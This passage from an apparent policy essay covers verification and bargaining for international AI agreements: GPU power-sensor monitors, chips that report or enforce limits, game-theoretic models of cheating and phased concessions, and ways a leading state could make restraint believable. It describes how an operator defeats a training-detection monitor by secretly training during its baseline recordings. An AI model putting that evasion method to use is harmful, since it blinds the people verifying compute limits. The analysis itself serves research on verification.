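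Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but recorded only the permitted work and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. His monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But an operator could defeat it by training secretly while the verifier made the original recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden training runs, without any sign of a fault. Testing it with undisguised training didn't expose the fault either, because the monitor still caught that.

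These results are promising, but they come from one chip in a laboratory. Kimpson used a very small model and didn't test whether an operator could beat the detector by adjusting the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite studies in which attackers used similar physical signals to recover a model's design, its weights or the text that users typed. A sensor that replaces visits by inspectors could therefore leak the secrets it is meant to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so a treaty could specify a slower sensor, which would presumably reveal less.

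Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record evidence of everything entering and leaving a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. That would avoid one of the hardest problems with special chips, but someone would still have to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

| Method | What it could expose | What researchers or governments have tested |
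|---|---|---|
| Visits and interviews | Layout, methods, the names of key staff | Decades of use for weapons, none under a treaty on AI |
| Power sensors | Possibly model designs and weights | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Devices on the network between chips | Data passing between chips, if the device is insecure | Not yet built and stress-tested for this purpose |
| Chips that report their own use | Little, if both sides can trust the chip | Some security features are already common, but not a treaty system |
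| Chips that enforce rules | Little, but they give others power over the owner | Proposals only |

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a small extra processor is sealed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the code, and could enforce the limit by blocking the run.

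If an agreement relies only on reporting, any state is free to quit. If one does, all of its chips are immediately available for the banned work, and so are every other state's. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that it could set off an extremely fast and dangerous race. Chips that enforce the rules would prevent such a sudden exit, because no state could rewrite the rules alone. To escape them, a state that can make its own chips would have to start producing unrestricted ones, which would give the others time to react.

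Enforcing limits through the chips themselves has its own danger, because a state might find a flaw that lets it unlock its chips while its rivals' chips remain restricted. It would then gain a much larger lead than it could by openly leaving an agreement based on reporting. If it could also block changes to the rules, its rivals would have no quick way to lift the restrictions on their own chips.

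Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth W, and losing one is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe, also worth nothing, with probability d. If the side that cheats first wins with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as

W (1 − d) q < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if q is below 0.74. Reporting should keep q not far above 0.5, because the other side can respond quickly. At 0.55, cheating is worth 0.74. If a flaw in enforcement chips pushed q up to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail.

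The values are guesses, and small changes to them shift the limit on q. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.56. Aarne and Petrie also admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If a defeated state still got 0.3, the limit would be 0.68 instead of 0.74. The overhang makes a race after a breakdown more dangerous, which raises d and, unexpectedly, makes each side less likely to start one.

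### Do such tools loosen the trade-off?

The best reason to think so is that a machine can check one fact without revealing anything else. The missile sensor of 1987 did this, and it helped turn a treaty that both sides had thought unsafe into one they could sign. A sealed processor could do the same for training runs. Large data centers are also easier to monitor than Saddam's Iraq was, because there are few of them, they use a lot of electricity, and private companies run many of them. If satellites and chip records already catch most cheating, inspectors need to catch only the rest.

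However, each side would have to trust the machine, and its rival may control the companies that make AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they contained any backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the extra processor together, or use two processors from different countries whose answers must match. They would also inspect a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a secret attempt to unlock a whole data center, but does little to protect a model's weights, because one compromised device might be enough to steal them.

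A neutral inspector wouldn't solve this problem either. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Building the devices will also take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for regulation and treaties, cites an estimate that strong physical security "could take several years" and repeats another study's description of remote enforcement as "unproven". Governments that wanted to sign soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors, sensors and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect low-tech methods to be critical if states need verification soon.

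Once human-level AI exists, an agreement would also have to cover running finished models, but the sensor tests check only for training. To rule out banned research by a running model, a verifier would have to know what the model was being asked to do. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep its weights in a few closely guarded places. That would help inspectors, but a rival would also know exactly where to strike.

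## Rewriting a term so that both sides can accept it

A term that fails the signing test can sometimes pass after a redraft, because the parties can change what they trade. Chadefaux built his 2011 article around a simple form of this idea. A state that fears a rival's growing strength usually fears particular things, such as a new fleet, troops near the border or a weapons program, and the rival could offer to give some of them up. Chadefaux asks why a coming shift in power would ever lead to war if the rival has that option.

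### Trading power itself

Chadefaux's doctoral dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), gives an example of the problem he wants to solve. A and B divide a territory in each of two rounds, and A's odds of winning a war will rise from a third to three quarters between them. War costs B 0.2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If B fights at once, it can expect two thirds of the territory in both rounds, which is worth about 1.07 after the cost of the war. If it waits, it will get only 0.05 in the second round. Even the whole territory in the first round would bring its total to 1.045, so B fights.

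In the 2011 article, Chadefaux adds a stock of resources that determines each side's odds of winning a war but that neither side values for its own sake. A now offers a division of both the territory and the resources. He proves that all wars then disappear, because A can always offer to leave the resources divided as they are and take a share of the territory equal to its current odds of winning. The odds don't change under this offer.

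With the numbers above, A gets a third of the territory and its odds of winning a war stay at a third. B gets 0.67 now and 0.47 in the second round, worth about 1.09 in total, which is more than it would get from war. A gets about 0.81, compared with 0.43 from war if fighting also costs it 0.2. Since A always has an offer that both sides prefer to fighting, it never gains by making one that B would refuse. The proof holds for states that dislike risk and for states that value the future differently.

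A doesn't have to give up all of its growth. If B also received the whole territory in the first round, lowering A's second-round odds from 0.75 to 0.72 would be enough to keep the peace. A drafter therefore only has to reduce a shift in power until the other side will accept it.

The proof assumes that a state's odds depend only on things the two sides can divide as finely as they like and hand over at once. Powell's breakdown test takes the shift in power as given, so it still applies to any part of a shift that the two sides can't trade away.

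### Compensation in practice

Chadefaux argues that states have made such trades for centuries. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited France's rebuilt navy to two thirds the size of Britain's because he feared a larger fleet would provoke Britain to attack.

His clearest case is the partition of Poland. By the end of 1769 Russia had taken Moldavia and Wallachia in a war against the Ottoman Empire, which brought its army close to Austria's eastern border. The Austrian minister Kaunitz declared that Austria couldn't let Russia destroy the balance of power. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland instead of fighting each other. Austria was worried less about the land Russia had gained than about the strength Russia would later draw from it, so Austria could be compensated with land of its own. But the bargain came at Poland's expense, and by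 1795 the three powers had divided up the rest of the country too. The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI at the expense of countries that aren't part of the negotiations.

The European Coal and Steel Community is a gentler example. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which could inspect and fine firms but could not force a government to comply. Chadefaux thinks the monitoring still mattered because it would give early warning of rearmament, and the rules were precise enough that a government couldn't pass off a sustained breach as an accident.

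The Community also let Germany's economy grow. The Treaty of Versailles had tried to keep Germany weak by capping its army at 100,000 men, demilitarising the Rhineland and placing the Saar's coal fields under French control for 15 years, but Germany rearmed in the 1930s. This comparison favours the Community, but in the 1950s France and West Germany also shared a fear of the Soviet Union and had American troops on their soil, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the peace came from pooling coal and steel.

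Concessions of this kind don't always work. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered his troops to pull back ten kilometres along the whole German border. General Joffre later had the order reversed, and the war began within days. Chadefaux chose his cases to illustrate the mechanism and didn't count failures against successes. He suspects that trades over power are more common than they look, since governments that expect a strong reaction may quietly decide not to build or conquer something. This is plausible but very hard to check.

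### Where the trade breaks down

The proof doesn't cover mixed objects such as territory, money and compute. In Fearon's model, two states bargaining over such an object still avoid war if their odds of winning change smoothly, but Chadefaux shows that this depends on both sides being equally patient.

In the dissertation's example, A holds a quarter of the territory, and its chance of winning a war is the square root of its share, so that chance starts at 0.5. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. There are two rounds, and A cares only about the first while B cares equally about both, so war is worth 0.4 to A and 0.9 to B. B prefers war to letting A have more than 0.38 of the territory, because a larger share would weaken B too much in the second round. A won't accept less than 0.40, so they fight. If A cared about the second round as much as B does, a share of 0.38 now would be worth about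 1.10 to it over both rounds, compared with 0.9 for war, and they would reach a deal.

The dangerous combination is therefore an impatient rising state and a patient declining one. A patient rising state can make generous concessions now because it expects to make up for them later. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might be such a combination, but he admits that nobody can observe discount rates directly.

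An impatient state should also be willing to give up future strength for little in return, if the agreement can separate that strength from what the state enjoys today. In the example, A's odds in the second round would be 0.63 if it took 0.40 of the territory. If A agreed to limit them to 0.60, B could accept. In an AI agreement, a short-sighted government would mind little about a cap that starts three years after signing, but the delay is risky because a later government would have to keep the promise.

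Third parties create another difficulty, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. Chadefaux models a state, B, bargaining first with a declining neighbour, C, and then with another neighbour, A. Suppose A's chance of defeating B is 0.7 if B has made concessions to C, 0.3 if B has defeated C, and 0.8 if B has lost to C. If B has an 80% chance of defeating C, A's chance after that war would average 0.4, compared with 0.7 after concessions. With δ at 0.9, B prefers to fight C whenever the costs of that war to both sides add up to less than 0.27. The problem gets worse as the number of neighbours grows, though the model leaves out alliances and any dealings between A and C, which Chadefaux calls unrealistic.

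In the dissertation, Chadefaux suggests a partial remedy, which is to give up capabilities that matter only against one rival. Iran could limit its long-range missiles without weakening itself against its close neighbours. A cap on compute would weaken a state against all its rivals, since chips are useful against everyone. A ban on a particular use, such as tracking one rival's submarines, is much better targeted but harder to verify.

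Leaders also face resistance at home. In 1930 a would-be assassin shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed the London Naval Agreement, which much of the army and the political right saw as a betrayal. A leader who overcomes such opposition still can't bind a successor. If a faction that values weapons for their own sake might take power, the other side may put little trust in a schedule of reductions, even if the present government intends to keep it.

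Knowledge is the hardest source of power to give back, but a state can compensate by giving up more material strength. Chadefaux describes power as M^α × I^(1−α), where M is material capability, I is everything immaterial and α is the weight on the material part. If α is 0.5, a state with twice its rival's knowledge is as strong as its rival when it has half the material capability. If α is 0.25, it must reduce its material capability to an eighth of its rival's to be equally strong.

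This answer holds in principle for AI, but the cuts would be severe. If software made each chip three times as productive every year, a country that wanted to keep its strength constant would have to give up two thirds of its chips each year. After five years it would have fewer than one in two hundred left. Those chips might still do as much work as the original stock, so hospitals and banks could carry on as before. But the country would have given up all the growth that better software made possible.

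### Offsets, payments and timing

These limits leave a drafter several ways to rewrite a term. Suppose a term would raise A's odds from 0.3 to 0.5, and each side would lose 0.15 in every period without a deal. B refuses because its odds would fall by 0.20.

An offset is a second term that shifts power the other way. If the second term lowers A's odds by 0.10, B's odds fall by a net 0.10 and B can sign. For limits on compute, the simplest offset is an unequal cap. In the earlier example, where the exponent in the power function was 1, an equal cap lowered the odds of a leader with 70% of the compute by 0.20. A 60:40 cap, the ratio Choiseul chose for the British and French navies, would lower them by only 0.10. The follower's odds would still rise from 30% to 40%, though its government may struggle to defend an unequal published ratio at home.

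An offset works best if both terms involve the same kind of object. Two governments can compare chips with chips, but they will probably disagree about how many missiles are worth a data center. The two terms should also take effect at the same speed. If a cap applies at once and its offset takes two years, B is 0.20 weaker in the meantime, and A can use that time to demand new terms.

A can also compensate B for the loss, preferably with something that won't add to B's strength. Chadefaux places objects on a scale from pure benefit to pure capability, but almost anything can move along it in an emergency, as when the French army used Paris taxis to carry troops to the Battle of the Marne in 1914. The choice of compensation therefore depends on how quickly and completely B could turn it into strength. Finished medicines are safer than cash, which is usually safer than computer chips.

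A payment alone can't make up for a large shift. B is 0.05 short in every period, and it can't rely on A to keep paying once A is stronger. With a discount factor of 0.95, even giving B the whole prize in the first period would raise the largest fall B can accept only from 0.15 to about 0.17. The parties would also have to shrink the shift from 0.20 to about 0.17.

Simultaneous steps protect a party that carries out its side of a trade when the other party doesn't. Suppose A and B each agree to a cut that lowers its own odds by 0.20. The two cuts cancel out, so both sides can sign. But if B goes first and A does nothing, B has lost 0.20. They can reduce this risk by dividing the cuts into four matching rounds, so that neither side is ever more than 0.05 behind and B can stop as soon as A misses a round. In October 2002, India and Pakistan announced troop withdrawals from their shared border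 within days of each other.

Whether a step should be reversible depends on who takes it. A rising state reassures its rival by giving up something it can't quickly rebuild, as the United States did when it scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty. A declining state wants to be able to take its concession back if the deal fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, B loses 0.20 in total from a fall of 0.20 if it can restore its position after one period, and 4 if it never can.

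In an AI agreement, both governments may see themselves as the declining side, and each will then want its own concessions to be reversible and the other's to be permanent. They could compromise by storing their surplus chips under joint seals, so that each could recover them at the same known speed. This keeps the balance equal but also makes it easier for both to resume racing.

### How far phasing helps

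Phasing is an attractive way to soften a term because it doesn't require either side to give up anything extra. As shown earlier, a shift from 0.3 to 0.5 in one period fails the breakdown test if war would destroy a tenth of the prize (0.175 against a limit of 0.111, at δ = 0.95). If the parties divide the shift into four equal steps, the test gives between 0.025 and 0.033 for each step, so every step passes easily.

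B still shouldn't sign. Its odds will fall by 0.20 in total, while it would lose only 0.15 per period without a deal. If B decides on one step at a time, it will accept each fall of 0.05 because each is below 0.15, and it will end up with a loss it would have refused as a whole. This gives a rising state a reason to prefer a series of small decisions. A drafter should therefore test the total shift as well as each step.

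A delay does make the loss slightly easier to accept, because a government gives less weight to later years. The next table includes this effect. The breakdown columns test the whole shift, assuming that B receives the entire prize until the last step. The signing columns give B's average fall, weighted by B's discount factor, if the first step comes at signing and another follows each year.

| Yearly steps | Breakdown test, δ = 0.95 (limit 0.111) | Breakdown test, δ = 0.99 (limit 0.111) | Average fall, δ = 0.95 (limit 0.15) | Average fall, δ = 0.99 (limit 0.15) |
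|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175, fails | 0.195, fails | 0.20, fails | 0.20, fails |
| 4 | 0.107, passes | 0.180, fails | 0.19, fails | 0.20, fails |
| 13 | Below 0, passes | 0.139, fails | Just under 0.15, passes | 0.19, fails |
| 62 | Below 0, passes | About 0, passes | 0.06, passes | Just under 0.15, passes |

At a discount factor of 0.95, phasing the shift over four years is just enough to prevent a breakdown, and phasing it over 13 years is enough for B to sign. A government with a discount factor of 0.99 would need about 62 years. Krainin describes the same effect, finding that slow shifts can still cause war if they persist. Phasing works by moving the loss into years that the present government cares less about, and B still ends up in the same position, so it offers little to an agreement meant to protect a long reflection.

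Chadefaux reaches a similar conclusion about how often the two sides should renegotiate. He argues that when they are dividing the source of power itself, frequent small concessions prevent war, because no single one is large enough to make the impatient side fight. He claims that frequent talks don't help when power shifts for outside reasons. His proof of the second claim drops a factor, and by his own condition, halving the time between rounds in his first example would restore peace, but only because the shortened game ends halfway through the shift. When the comparison covers the whole shift, as in the table, the result depends on how long the shift takes, regardless of how many times the two sides meet during it.

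Phasing is much more useful when both sides make cuts. In the example with four matching rounds, phasing limited what either side could lose to 0.05, and the final balance was the same as at the start. So a drafter should phase exchanges and be suspicious of a schedule in which power moves in only one direction.

### Reassurance from a state about to pull ahead

Sometimes a state can't or won't trade away its coming lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the case in which the United States develops powerful AI well before anyone else and gains a decisive strategic advantage. They think such an advantage may be technically impossible. But if China or Russia believed it was coming, and that the United States would use it to destroy them as independent states, they might attack first.

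"Restraint" has a narrower meaning here than in a restraint agreement. The United States would still build the AI, but would commit not to "trample" its rivals, that is, threaten their survival. Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might not believe this commitment. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power. The country's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

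They adapt a standard signalling game to compare ways of making the promise believable. Suppose that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work, whether the state pays at once or in instalments. An aggressive state would pay up to 110 to avoid the war and dominate later, while a restrained state would pay at most 10 to avoid the war. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too.

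A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise can work, but it has to be at least 100. Both types of state would then keep the promise, so the rival wouldn't need to know which type it was facing. Reputational damage is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments may be unable to punish a country that has grown more powerful than they are.

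Patell and Guest find deposits more promising, because the penalty is material. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. If the United States held 70 units of compute and its rival 30, and 20 of the American units were abroad, losing those 20 would cut the American share from 70% to 62.5%. That might deter a country with a modest lead, but probably not one that could already disarm its rivals. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

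The most ambitious options would make an attack impossible or self-defeating. Developers could build AI systems that can't or won't design certain weapons. Engineers could design weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that stop working inside another country's airspace. An automatic system could shut down key military data centers if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this shutdown to the Iran deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief.

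They also explain why each of these might fail. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival couldn't easily confirm that no secret system existed. An AI that refuses to design weapons can still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. Either side might try to fool a system that has to recognise an attack. A location limit is harder to get around by deception, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. It is also a targeted concession of the kind Chadefaux recommends, since a missile that can't enter Chinese airspace still works everywhere else. But the limit would have to cover most of the American arsenal before China could rely on it.

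For the near term, Patell and Guest propose a package of weaker measures. Developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The government would appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress would get more say before a first strike. The wording of a law giving Congress that say would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest expect any one of these measures to be inadequate but hope that several together might be enough.

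They are most doubtful when a rival is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. A credible promise is then very difficult to make, and they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the strongest mechanisms today. They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival. In their game, a rival holds back as long as its chance of being trampled is smaller than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be 20 times as bad as the war, the limit is 5%.

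Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined chance is 10%, above the rival's limit of 5%, so the rival attacks. Measures that cut the 40% to 20% would bring the combined chance down to the limit.

The same measures could raise the other two figures. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons are coming, although they expect the rules' reassuring effect to be stronger. If the rules raised the first figure from 50% to 70%, the combined chance would be 7%, and the rival would again prefer to attack.
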